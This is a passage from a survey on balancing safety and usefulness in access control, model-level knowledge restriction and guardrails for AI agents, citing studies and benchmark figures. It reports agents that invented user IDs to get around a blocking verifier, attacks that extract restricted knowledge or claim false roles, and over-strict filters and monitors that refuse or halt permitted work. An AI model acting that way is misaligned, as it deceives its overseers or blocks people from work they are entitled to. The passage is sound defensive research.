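- A *workflow slice* $G$ lists requests of which the policy must allow at least one, so $\mathrm{sem}(P) \cap \mathrm{sem}(G) \neq \emptyset$.

A policy that denies every request satisfies every ceiling but violates any floor that contains a request. Every policy satisfies an empty floor, so AutoCedar checks that each floor it builds contains at least one request. If a floor's conditions contradict each other, AutoCedar finds a smallest set of conditions that causes the conflict.

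A language model then writes the policy, and each failed test shows whether the rules need loosening or tightening. In one run on a conference system's requirements, the first draft stopped a reviewer from reading their own submitted review. A floor exposed the error, and the second draft passed all 79 checks. In a comparison on 100 tasks, GPT-5.5 passed every test on 85 tasks when given only the task description and the vocabulary, on 94 with ordinary solver feedback, and on all 100 with AutoCedar's directions.

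A policy can pass its tests without expressing what the organisation wanted. Vatsa and colleagues also compared AutoCedar's policies with independently compiled reference policies in 200 cases. AutoCedar returned 197 policies, all of which passed its own tests, but 19 of them allowed a different set of requests from the reference. When the same model wrote the policies directly, 68 of 200 failed to match the reference.

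These tests also check only one request at a time. The payment team's floors might require that Ann and Ben may prepare, Ann may approve and Cal may pay. A policy can pass all of these tests and still let Ann make the payment impossible to finish by preparing it herself. A monitor that prevented this by refusing her request would violate the floor that lets her prepare. To check whether the payment can be finished, the team also needs to test workflow satisfiability.

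### Overrides and workarounds

If a case gets stuck anyway, an administrator can grant someone extra permission, which departs from the original policy, or cancel the case, which interrupts the business. Dos Santos and Ranise consider it ideal to avoid this choice.

Emergency override, also called break-glass access, prepares for the choice. A hospital might let any doctor open any patient's record after declaring an emergency and giving a reason. The system records the access and alerts a reviewer. A monitor can still enforce the revised rule, "no access without either permission or a recorded emergency", but someone must separately review the access later. Without that review, any doctor willing to type a reason can open any patient's record.

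The override should relax the rules as little as possible. If Ann has prepared the payment and nobody else can approve it, letting her approve her own work would defeat the purpose of requiring different people. If a manager gets temporary permission to approve it instead, an authorisation changes but the constraint remains, so three different people still handle the payment.

Override works best when a reviewer can reverse a wrong decision, for instance by recovering a payment. A review can't make a disclosed medical record secret again, although it may deter misuse. The log also helps improve the policy. If it shows that staff declare the same emergency every week, the ordinary rule is probably too strict.

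Without a usable override, people may work around the rules. Before going on holiday, Ben could give Ann his password. She could then prepare payments as Ben and approve them as herself. The log would show three different users for every payment, so an auditor would find no violation, although one person had done two of the steps. The monitor enforces its rule on accounts, and the rule protects the company only if nobody uses another person's account. An overly strict policy can therefore weaken protection, and an automated check of the policy won't detect this.

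## Can a model give one user what it withholds from another?

A file server can open a payroll file for one employee and refuse it to another, because the file is a separate object with its own permissions. A language model's knowledge is spread across weights that all users share, so an ordinary access rule cannot restrict part of that knowledge to certain users.

Content filters judge the request or the answer rather than the user. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues that content often isn't enough to decide whether a model should answer. His example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher may need the answer, but so may somebody who wants to make a virus that escapes the immune system, so the filter must either block the researcher or help the attacker. Attackers can also split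 an obviously harmful request into several ordinary-looking questions like this one. Users can explain why they are asking, but that doesn't solve the problem because anyone can invent an explanation.

### Checking the person as well as the question

Wybitul proposes that a system refuse such questions by default and answer them for people with verified credentials. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and choose a check for each. In his example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge requires no check, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. A classifier assigns each output to a category, and the system checks whether the user has the credentials that category requires. If one is missing, the system refuses and shows the user which one is needed. If the classification is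 uncertain, the system can hold the answer for further review.

Suppose 1,000 people ask about surface proteins and ten of them intend harm. Suppose also that 80% of the legitimate users have the certificate and one of the ten attackers gets one. A model that requires the certificate then refuses 198 legitimate users and answers one attacker. Refusing everyone would block all 990 legitimate users, and answering everyone would help all ten attackers.

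Wybitul points out that legitimate users can only gain from a verification requirement if the system would otherwise have refused them, and that safety need not suffer as long as the check deters almost all attackers. If the system would have answered, the check makes some legitimate users worse off. He estimates that even a crude system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, though a far larger share of a virologist's.

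Some of the 198 may live in a country that doesn't issue the certificate, or work outside any institution that could help them get one. Wybitul suggests manual approval for them. Identity checks cost under $2 per person, but they connect real names to sensitive questions, which risks surveillance and leaks. The classifier can still put a harmless answer in a restricted category. Some dangerous knowledge may also consist entirely of parts that harmless work needs. A credential shows who is asking but not why, and its holder can lend it to someone else, as Ben could lend Ann his password. Wybitul has not tested the proposal.

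### Separate models and combined models

The provider also needs a way to make the model's answers depend on the credential. Any test of such a method has to measure both what unauthorised users can extract and how well the model serves authorised ones, because a model that refuses everyone leaks nothing but is useless to authorised users.

The simplest method is to train one model for each access level, using only the documents that users at that level may read. A model can't repeat a document it wasn't trained on, but it also has less text to learn from. Wybitul considers separate models impractical for a large provider, which might have to maintain dozens of them.

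Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *DOMBA*, combine two models so that a secret known to only one of them rarely comes out:

1. Divide the access levels into two groups, keeping levels that share secrets together, and train one model on each group.
2. For users at a given level, train the other group's model further on that level's documents. Both models have then seen what these users may read.
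3. At each step, combine the two models' probabilities for the next token $t$ by the rule

$$p(t) \propto \min\left(\frac{p_1(t)}{G_1},\ \frac{p_2(t)}{G_2}\right),$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the geometric means of each model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens and the next one could reveal the name of a secret supplier. The model trained on the contract gives the name a probability of 90% and divides the rest equally among the other tokens. The other model gives every token 0.1%. An ordinary average would give the name about 45%, while the rule above gives it about 0.1%. If the user is allowed to read the contract, both models have been trained on it, so the name keeps a high probability.

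Segal and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the two models guarantees a tighter cap than the minimum does on how far a token's relative probability can rise above its value in either model. They tested the method on recipes and film reviews, treating each type of dish or each film as an access level. In the next table, the attack score is the chance that an attacker's method ranks a real secret above a decoy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text that its user is allowed to read, so lower is better.

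| Method | Attack score, recipes | Attack score, reviews | Perplexity, recipes | Perplexity, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 0.81 | 0.83 | 15.6 | 41.6 |
| One model per access level | not tested | not tested | 27.9 | 54.2 |
| DOMBA | 0.54 | 0.62 | 16.9 | 42.5 |

DOMBA therefore kept nearly all the benefit of the larger training set while making the attack much less effective. However, the base model is a 2018 model with only 117 million parameters, and predicting text well is only an indirect sign that a model answers questions well. The method also runs two models for every answer, and it fails if a secret appears in both groups. If one department shares secrets with all the others, no suitable split into two groups exists.

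### Keys and permission labels

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SUDOLM*, keep all the knowledge in one model and train it to respond to a secret key, a string of ten random tokens in the system prompt (the part of the input that normally holds the operator's instructions). The model learns to favor answering restricted questions fully when the key is present and refusing them when it is absent. It answers public questions with or without the key. Liu and colleagues prefer this to an outside filter because an ordinary model may mix public and restricted knowledge in one response. The filter would then withhold the whole response, even if public knowledge alone could have answered the question.

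Liu and colleagues measure safety by precision, the share of the model's answers that the user was entitled to, and liveness by recall, the share of permitted requests that the model answered. For comparison, they include a model that refuses every medical question regardless of the key. It has 100% precision but only 33% recall.

With Llama 3 8B, SudoLM reached 99.7% precision and 100% recall when the restricted subject was medicine. When it was facts about invented authors, precision was 98.9% and recall was 95.3%, so the model failed to answer roughly one in 21 permitted requests. With the key, its medical answers scored 92.5 out of 100, compared with 91.8 for a model with the same medical training but no access control.

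Liu and colleagues tried 30 wrong keys, and the models refused every restricted question. Thirty guesses are a weak test, but a key of ten random tokens has far too many possible combinations for guessing to be the main danger. A leaked key is more worrying, because all authorised users share the same one and the provider would have to retrain the model to change it. A provider could reduce this risk by checking the user's identity and inserting the key itself, so that users never see it. The method also has only two access levels, so it can't give one person access to chemistry and another access to biology.

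*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses permission labels, which allow many levels. The system prompt lists the user's permissions, and documents and tools have their own labels. Before answering, the model has to write down which permission the request needs, which permissions the user has, and whether they match. Its training examples include users with the right permission, the wrong one, and none.

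Attacks aimed at extracting restricted knowledge from Llama and Mistral models succeeded at most 0.3% of the time. They succeeded more often against the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. When the user had no permission at all, between 4% and 10% of attempts on it succeeded for all but one type of prompt.

Li and colleagues describe accuracy for authorised users as nearly identical to that of ordinary fine-tuning. This is true of tool calls, where the difference was under one percentage point for every model, but accuracy on general-knowledge questions was 3 to 10 points lower.

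Li and colleagues also tested SudoLM, and it did badly on both measures. With Llama, 79% of requests from users with the wrong permission succeeded, and the model answered only 24% of questions correctly for authorised users on a test of hazardous knowledge. But their version used permission labels in the prompt instead of a secret key, so the result is weak evidence about the original design.

Another experiment inserted a false statement of a mismatch into the model's written check for a user with valid permission. The refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%. This is good evidence that the answer depends on the check, but it also means one misread label can cause the model to refuse an entitled user.

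### Changing the computation inside the model

A provider can also leave the weights alone and adjust the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a request. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, do this for a company with five departments:

1. Run sample requests under each department's permission and average the activations, which gives one reference point per department.
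2. For a new request, measure how far the activations are from the reference point for the user's department.
3. If the distance is small, answer normally. If it is very large, refuse.
4. In between, shift the activations towards the user's reference point and away from those of the other departments.

The next table compares this method with writing the access rules into the prompt. In most of the attacks, users claimed a role they didn't have. The service score measures how well the answers met requests within the user's permission, up to a maximum of 1.

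| Model | Successful attacks, rules in prompt (%) | Successful attacks, steering (%) | Service score, rules in prompt | Service score, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.8 | 9.3 | 0.761 | 0.783 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.8 | 10.1 | 0.840 | 0.839 |
| Gemma 7B | 31.0 | 8.4 | 0.812 | 0.752 |

Steering cut successful attacks by about two thirds or more, but authorised users of Gemma got noticeably worse service. The design accepts some interference with legitimate requests: Zhang and colleagues set the limit for normal answering so that 95% of authorised requests in their calibration data fell below it, and the system steers or refuses the remaining 5% or so. All the requests were synthetic, and another language model judged the answers.

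Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, apply the security principle of least privilege, which grants each request only the access it needs. They restrict the computation itself. A language model multiplies its activations by large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Rauba and colleagues replace a matrix $W$ with a sum of simple pieces and use only the first $g$ of them:

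$$W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} b_i a_i.$$

Here each $b_i$ is a column of numbers and each $a_i$ is a row. A low $g$ reduces the computations the model can perform, and the highest $g$ is meant to restore the original model. The provider can therefore change a user's access from one request to the next without keeping several models.

In tests on a small Qwen model, reducing $g$ in selected parts lowered performance in chemistry and biology while leaving other subjects largely intact. In another test, a system began with a low setting and raised it whenever the model was uncertain. This saves computation on easy tasks, but an access-control system would also need a fixed ceiling for each user, because otherwise an unauthorised user could gain access by asking a hard question.

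These experiments vary the subject and difficulty of the task, so they don't measure how often unauthorised users succeed or how well the model serves a biologist with full access. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that clever prompting or further training might recover the suppressed abilities.

### Restricted-access programmes

Developers already offer some users more than others, mostly by simpler means such as changing the filters around a shared model or providing separate models for different access levels. OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cybersecurity began in May 2026 and gained two tiers in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the extra filters that screen cybersecurity requests, so they can use it to find vulnerabilities, review code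 or analyse malware. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can test whether an attack on a vulnerability would succeed.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports OpenAI's figures for a set of sensitive requests, such as bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Removing the filters for Blue members made little difference because the general model refuses most of these requests. Blue is meant for more routine defensive work, so the 2.0% doesn't measure how useful it is to its members. The figures also cover only service to authorised users, not how often an impostor gets approval or an approved user misuses the model.

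GPT-5.6-Cyber is open to individuals as well as organisations, but they must verify their identity and sign a legal statement that their use is authorised (Business Today's *OpenAI makes GPT 5.6 cyber less restricted for trusted cybersecurity researchers*). OpenAI is also introducing hardware security keys, which make accounts harder to share or steal, and plans to monitor use of the model more closely.

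Approval helps little if a defender can't afford the service. In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for groups such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source projects. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) notes that the money is intended for use within six months and takes the form of credit for OpenAI's products. At the time of the announcement, Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. Without the number of applications, we can't tell from this figure how many qualified defenders OpenAI turned away.

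Large institutions have benefited. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the EU's cybersecurity agency used the company's models to find four vulnerabilities in software used across EU institutions, and a Polish response team used them to help find six in router software. All four of the EU agency's findings led to published fixes.

Anthropic launched a cybersecurity coalition, Project Glasswing, shortly before OpenAI launched Daybreak, according to WAM's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity initiative* (2026). Anthropic's application process for using Mythos in biology or cybersecurity is for organisations, so it may exclude independent researchers, as Wybitul's certificates could.

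Delay can also make permitted help useless. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that staff at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had been unable to use leading models while responding to an attack, and that Daybreak Blue closes this gap. It does so only for teams that already have approval when an attack begins or can get it within hours.

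## Can an agent obey its rules and still finish its task?

When a filter blocks one of an agent's steps, the agent may not find another way to finish the task. It may repeat the blocked step until it runs out of turns, or give up. The block can also leave the task half done, whereas a refused question usually leaves a chat user where they started. Suppose an airline's assistant moves a customer to another flight by cancelling the old booking and then making a new one. If the filter allows the cancellation but blocks the new booking, the customer has no flight, even though the assistant has broken no rule.

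Action-level safety concerns single steps, and a typical measure is the share of forbidden steps that a filter stops. Task-level safety concerns whole runs. In a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, measure it by the safe success rate:

$$\mathrm{SSR} = \frac{\text{tasks completed correctly without breaking a rule}}{\text{all tasks}}.$$

A low rate can mean that the agent broke rules or that it didn't finish its tasks. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) therefore also reports the unsafe success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completed while breaking a rule.

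*The Verifier Tax* tested agents on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies. A verifier checked each proposed action and intercepted forbidden ones in up to 94% of episodes, but the agents often failed to revise their actions within the turn limit. According to Dantas and colleagues, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. When the verifier blocked them, some agents invented a user ID, and when it blocked that too, they invented another. The survey describes the 94% as a share of unsafe actions, but one episode can contain several unsafe actions, so the two measures differ.

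The result comes from one study of two open models, and no one has replicated its figures. Dantas and colleagues give this evidence their lowest rating. They also suggest that agents may cope so badly because models have seen few conversations in training in which a filter rejects a step, so each block puts them in an unfamiliar situation, where one mistake leads to another. If a model makes mistakes at a rate $\varepsilon$ per step, the total over $T$ steps can then grow in proportion to $T^2\varepsilon$ instead of $T\varepsilon$. None of the studies they reviewed tests this explanation.

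### How small errors add up

Even an accurate filter can interrupt many long tasks. If it wrongly blocks a share $f$ of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, a task of $n$ harmless steps runs without interruption with probability $(1-f)^n$. For $f = 0.5\%$ and $n = 100$, this is about 0.61, so the filter interrupts about 39% of such tasks.

| Harmless steps wrongly blocked | 20-step tasks interrupted | 100-step tasks | 500-step tasks |
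|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.05% | 1% | 5% | 22% |

An agent can still finish its task after an interruption. If it recovers from a wrong block with probability $r$, it completes the run with probability $(1-f(1-r))^n$, ignoring its other mistakes. Recovering from nine wrong blocks in ten therefore moves its completion probability from the first row of the table to the second, so teaching an agent to recover can help as much as making the filter wrongly block a tenth as often.

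Real errors aren't independent. A filter that misreads one customer's name may block every step of that customer's task without affecting other customers. If each task has 100 steps and the filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of all steps, the share of interrupted tasks could range from 0.5%, if all the errors fall in the same few tasks, to 50%, if no task contains more than one. A developer therefore has to count interrupted tasks directly.

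*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which formal monitors caught most attacks in recorded runs but raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs. If each run had 100 steps and errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of only 0.35% per step would produce that figure.

### Correcting a step instead of refusing it

An earlier model for recovery came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) place a shield between the learner and its environment. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic and supplies a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm then finds the states from which the learner can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does, much as the procedure for building a supervisor does. The shield allows any action that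 is certain to keep the learner within those states and replaces any other action with one that is. The learner therefore always has a safe next action.

A household example in *PROBGUARD* (Wang and Wei, 2026) shows why replacing an agent's action can be better than halting the agent. A robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Suppose it has gone to fetch a parcel and is three minutes' walk from the kitchen. A monitor that halts the robot there will cause the violation it was meant to prevent, because the robot will still be away when the ten minutes are up. A shield turns the robot round after seven minutes at the latest, which leaves it enough time to walk back.

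The safe continuation isn't necessarily useful. If fetching the parcel takes twelve minutes, the shield will turn the robot back every time. The robot should switch the stove off before leaving, but the safety rule doesn't require this. To ensure that the robot can still fetch the parcel, the designer has to include the finished task in the specification, as supervisory control does with marked states.

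Computing a shield this way requires a model of the environment small enough to search. Control engineers also use a numerical version. Let $\ell(s)$ be a safety margin that is positive when state $s$ is acceptable, such as the distance to the car in front minus a minimum distance. The value of a state is

$$V(s) = \min\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s_a)\},$$

where $s_a$ is the state after action $a$. $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A guardrail can let an action through if $V(s_a)$ is positive and otherwise substitute the action with the highest value.

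*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya et al., 2025) applies this approach to language-model agents and trains the guardrail by reinforcement learning. The paper reports that, in simulated driving and online shopping, the guardrail steered agents away from outcomes such as collisions and bankruptcy while preserving task performance. The case for correction is clearest in driving, since an agent can't make a car at full speed safe by refusing to choose an action. But a learned estimate of $V$ can be wrong, so this guardrail offers less certainty than a shield computed from a correct model.

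Robots can also use the masks described earlier for text. Some robot models write their next movement as a token, and *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2025) restricts which tokens they can choose. Its rules are in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as "stay half a metre from the wall". The decoder predicts where each movement would take the robot and excludes those that would break a rule. This requires no retraining, but the guarantee depends on accurate predictions. Looking only one movement ahead can also leave a robot with no safe movement, for example when it approaches a wall too fast, even though every earlier movement was allowed.

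### Intervening on a prediction

Wang and Wei's system, ProbGuard, estimates the probability that a run will stay safe and intervenes when it falls below a threshold. It describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and counts how often one combination of facts follows another in recorded runs. In the stove example, 31 of 184 recorded steps from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to the stove being on, so ProbGuard gives that step a probability of about 17%. It combines these step probabilities to get the estimate for the whole run.

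Wang and Wei tested two responses on simulated household tasks. One halts the agent, and the other adds a warning to its prompt so that it can choose a different action. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, and ProbGuard learned from 30 recorded runs per task.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.63 | 59.38 |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17 | 48.96 |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35 | 41.14 |
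| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20 | 20.31 |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60 | 10.42 |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07 | 47.74 |

The strictest halting monitor prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but it also prevented more than four-fifths of task completions. This is unsurprising because its threshold of 0.9 means that it halts a run as soon as the predicted risk exceeds 10%. If the prediction is right, a halted run may have had almost a 90% chance of staying safe.

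Warning the agent did better on both measures than halting it at a threshold of 0.5. With warnings, the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without a monitor. Dantas and colleagues report 80.4% as the completion rate itself, but that rate was 47.74%. Halting at a threshold of 0.9 was still much safer than warning, so a developer might prefer it where one unsafe run could start a fire.

High thresholds also produced many false alarms in simulated driving. Of the runs with no violation, ProbGuard flagged none at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5, and all at 0.7. These runs came from only six scenarios, so the exact rates mean little.

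### Checking a call while the agent writes it

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues tested on retail tasks, gives the agent another attempt before anything happens. The developer writes rules about the order of tool calls, such as "before looking up an order, confirm that this user owns it". When the model writes a call, Agent-C works as follows:

1. Add the proposed call to the record of earlier calls.
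2. Ask a solver whether any sequence of later calls could still satisfy every rule.
3. If so, carry out the call. If not, discard it and let the model write another.
4. After a fixed number of failures, record an error message that the model sees on its next turn.

Agent-C can rewind the text to an earlier point when it runs on an open model, but it has to send the whole prompt again with a closed one. Rewinding worked better in a test with Qwen3-8B, which completed 42.1% of retail tasks with rewinding and 36.5% with repeated prompts.

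The solver checks only whether the record can be extended under the rules, not whether the remaining calls would help the customer or whether the tools would accept them. The theorems about Agent-C likewise cover only compliance, so they would hold even for an agent that produced nothing but error messages.

Task completion therefore has to be measured in experiments. The next table gives results for Qwen3-32B. A task counts as completed only if the agent also obeyed the policy. DynaGuard uses a second language model as a judge, and AgentSpec checks hand-written rules.

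| Guard | Retail: obeyed policy (%) | Retail: completed (%) | Airline: obeyed policy (%) | Airline: completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |

On retail tasks, the judge doubled the share of runs that obeyed the policy but cut completions by more than half. Agent-C doubled completions. On airline tasks, AgentSpec completed slightly more tasks than Agent-C despite breaking the policy in about a fifth of runs, so full compliance doesn't always mean the most completed tasks.

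Stronger models gained less. On retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 76.5% to 80.5% and GPT-5 from 71.0% to 73.6%. On airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 42.0% to 43.5% and GPT-5 from 38.0% to 42.8%. Because the measure excludes tasks that the agent completed while breaking a rule, we can't tell from these figures whether Agent-C helped agents finish more work or only made the finished work compliant. Checking also took time. With Qwen3-32B, the average ordinary task took 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a guard.

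### When blocking a step saves the task

Taking a forbidden step sometimes makes the task impossible to complete correctly. If an assistant cancels a booking that the policy protects, the airline's records are wrong, and the assistant may be unable to repair them later. A filter that blocks the cancellation keeps the correct result reachable.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured this effect on airline tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that scores the final state of the database. The benchmark's airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. In 78% of the failures with GPT-4o mini, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error. Reddy and colleagues added four gates, small programs that read the database before a change and either allow the change or reject it with a reason. One blocks ineligible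 cancellations, and another blocks changes to the number of passengers.

The gates raised success from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. On the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, the change was small enough to be due to chance. The agent also became more consistent. Its chance of succeeding in all five attempts at a task rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test.

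Most of the benefit came from the cancellation gate. In an audit, Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked change with the correct solution. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were right, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks were wrong. Removing the baggage gate from a larger set of five gates raised the success rate by three percentage points. An exact rule can therefore over-block as badly as a poor classifier if its author encodes the policy wrongly.

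A correct block doesn't guarantee recovery either. In one task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. In another, a customer gave false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. The right outcome was to leave the booking alone, and agents with the gate succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with at most one in 16 without it.

Gates also help less when the tools already reject many forbidden requests, as they do in the retail version of τ²-bench. There, success on eight tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, a difference that could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues attribute much of the drop to a faulty gate that rejected the agent's corrected requests. Enforcement is thus most likely to help the agent finish its task when the forbidden step would spoil the result, the check is accurate, and the agent can find a permitted alternative. It hinders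 completion when the check is wrong, when it can only halt the agent, or when the agent finds no alternative.

### Planning a permitted route in advance

An agent is more likely to find a permitted way to finish its task if it plans before acting. In Soteria, a system by He, Desai and colleagues (2026), the agent first writes its plan as a flowchart, with tool calls as arrows and conditions that decide which arrow to follow. A program verifier then checks that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck at any step, and that every path through it obeys the policy.

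In one example, a customer asks to cancel a reservation. The agent's first plan is to look up the reservation, calculate how long ago the customer booked, and cancel if it was within 24 hours. The policy also forbids cancelling once any flight has been flown, but the plan doesn't check for this, so the verifier rejects it. The agent has to repair the plan before acting on the booking.

The agent may still depart from a verified plan, or run out of attempts to repair a faulty one, so a monitor also checks each call. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent consults the plan for the remaining steps. The plan can also include duties that a blocking filter can't enforce. For instance, one rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. The verifier ensures that every path to a completed task includes this step, and the system checks for unfinished duties at the end.

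He and colleagues define a plan as useful if it leaves the environment in the state the task intended. Plans may halt when they can't proceed safely, so a plan that halts immediately could pass the three checks. Such a plan would not meet this definition of usefulness whenever the task required a change to the environment.

The next table gives the percentage of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed. Toolathlon consists of long tasks with files, documents and command-line tools.

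| Tasks | No guard, all completions | No guard, no rule broken | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0 | 52.0 | 88.0 |
| Retail | 53.5 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| Toolathlon | 30.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

With Soteria, no completed task broke a rule, largely because the monitor blocks calls that would break the same formal rules He and colleagues used to count violations. They also corrected and added rules while auditing the results. The gain in completed airline and retail tasks is more informative.

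In a separate comparison on airline tasks, Gemini 3 Flash with verified plans but no monitor completed 62% of tasks, 38% without breaking a rule. Adding the monitor left total completions at 62% and made all of them compliant. By contrast, AgentSpec's monitor, which works without verified plans, lowered total completions from 53.5% to 44.7% on retail tasks with Opus 4.6.

Planning costs more in conversations, because Soteria writes a new plan at each turn. An airline task with Opus 4.6 cost about $0.80, compared with $0.32 without a guard. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

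He et al. conclude that agents need not trade utility for safety, but the Toolathlon results only partly support this. Without a guard, Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks but broke at least one rule in eight of those 13. With Soteria, it completed eight tasks, all within the rules. If the unguarded agent's only violation in a task was not reading back a file that was correct anyway, the user would have preferred the unguarded agent. If the agent had overwritten something it should have read first, the user would probably have preferred no result.

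## What limits are proved on being both safe and useful?

The experiments above show trade-offs for particular filters, models and tasks, and a better design might avoid them. Some theorems apply to every possible design, but their assumptions differ from the conditions deployed systems face.

Most of these theorems build on a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) introduced in *Language Generation in the Limit*. A language here is any infinite set of strings, such as all valid JSON texts.

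1. An opponent secretly picks a language $K$ from a list $L_1, L_2, \ldots$ that the generator knows.
2. At each step $t$, the opponent reveals a string from $K$. The opponent may repeat strings, but every string in $K$ has to appear eventually.
3. The generator outputs a string. It can check whether a string belongs to a given language on the list, but nobody tells it whether its output was valid.

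Let $S_t$ be the set of strings revealed by step $t$. The generator succeeds if, from some step onwards, every output is in $K \setminus S_t$, meaning it is valid and new. A generator that stops producing output or keeps repeating its examples therefore fails.

### Valid outputs from an unknown language

In an older version of the game, the player must name $K$. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no method can do this in general, even if the list contains only languages that finite automata recognise. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every countable list, one whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

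Suppose the strings are positive whole numbers. The list starts with $A$, which contains all of them, and continues with $B_1, B_2, \ldots$, where $B_k$ contains the numbers from 1 to $k$ and all multiples of $10^k$. For example, $B_3 = \{1, 2, 3, 1000, 2000, \ldots\}$. If the target is $A$, the generator can never establish this, because any finite set of numbers is also contained in some $B_k$.

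The generator can still succeed. At each step it checks more of the list and keeps each language that contains all the revealed strings and lies inside every earlier language that contains them. It then outputs a new string from the last language it kept. After the opponent reveals 1, 2 and 3, the generator keeps $A$ and $B_3$ and outputs 1,000. This is a mistake if the target is $B_4$, but the opponent must eventually reveal 4, and the generator then switches to multiples of 10,000.

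The same strategy works for any countable list. Only finitely many languages come before $K$, and each one that lacks some string of $K$ drops out when the opponent reveals that string. Once all of these have dropped out, $K$ lies inside every earlier language that still fits, so the generator keeps $K$, and any language it keeps further down the list lies inside $K$. From then on its outputs are always valid, and it never runs out of new ones because every language is infinite.

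The strategy can also leave out most of the language. If the target is $A$ and the opponent counts upwards, the generator outputs multiples of a million after six numbers and multiples of a billion after nine. All the outputs are valid, but they come from an ever smaller part of $A$.

In Alpern and Schneider's terms, "eventually every output is valid" is a liveness property, since no finite series of mistakes rules it out. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out bad outputs early on, and an operator can't use it to determine when the mistakes have stopped.

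Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, count the mistakes instead. Suppose two candidate languages share exactly $n$ strings, and the opponent reveals those first. The generator's next new string can belong to at most one of the two languages, so the opponent can make it a mistake by choosing the other language as the target. Since $n$ can be arbitrarily large, this mistake can come arbitrarily late, even though it may be the only one the generator makes.

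For a list of $N$ languages, their algorithm makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, or nine for 1,000 languages. Each language starts with a weight of 1. The generator outputs the new string whose containing languages have the most total weight. It then drops languages that the next revealed string contradicts and doubles the weight of every remaining language that does not contain the string it output. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true language $K$, but the total weight never exceeds $N$, so there can be at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes. For an infinite list, the number of mistakes can grow as slowly as the logarithm of $K$'s position. However, the last mistake may come later than under earlier algorithms, and any algorithm that keeps their guarantees on timing can make a number of mistakes proportional to $K$'s position.

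### Covering the valid outputs

A user usually needs an answer to a particular request, so a stream of arbitrary valid strings is of little use. Kleinberg and Mullainathan partly address this with a version of the game in which the opponent supplies a prompt at each step and the generator must complete it. Later work studies how much of $K$ a generator can cover.

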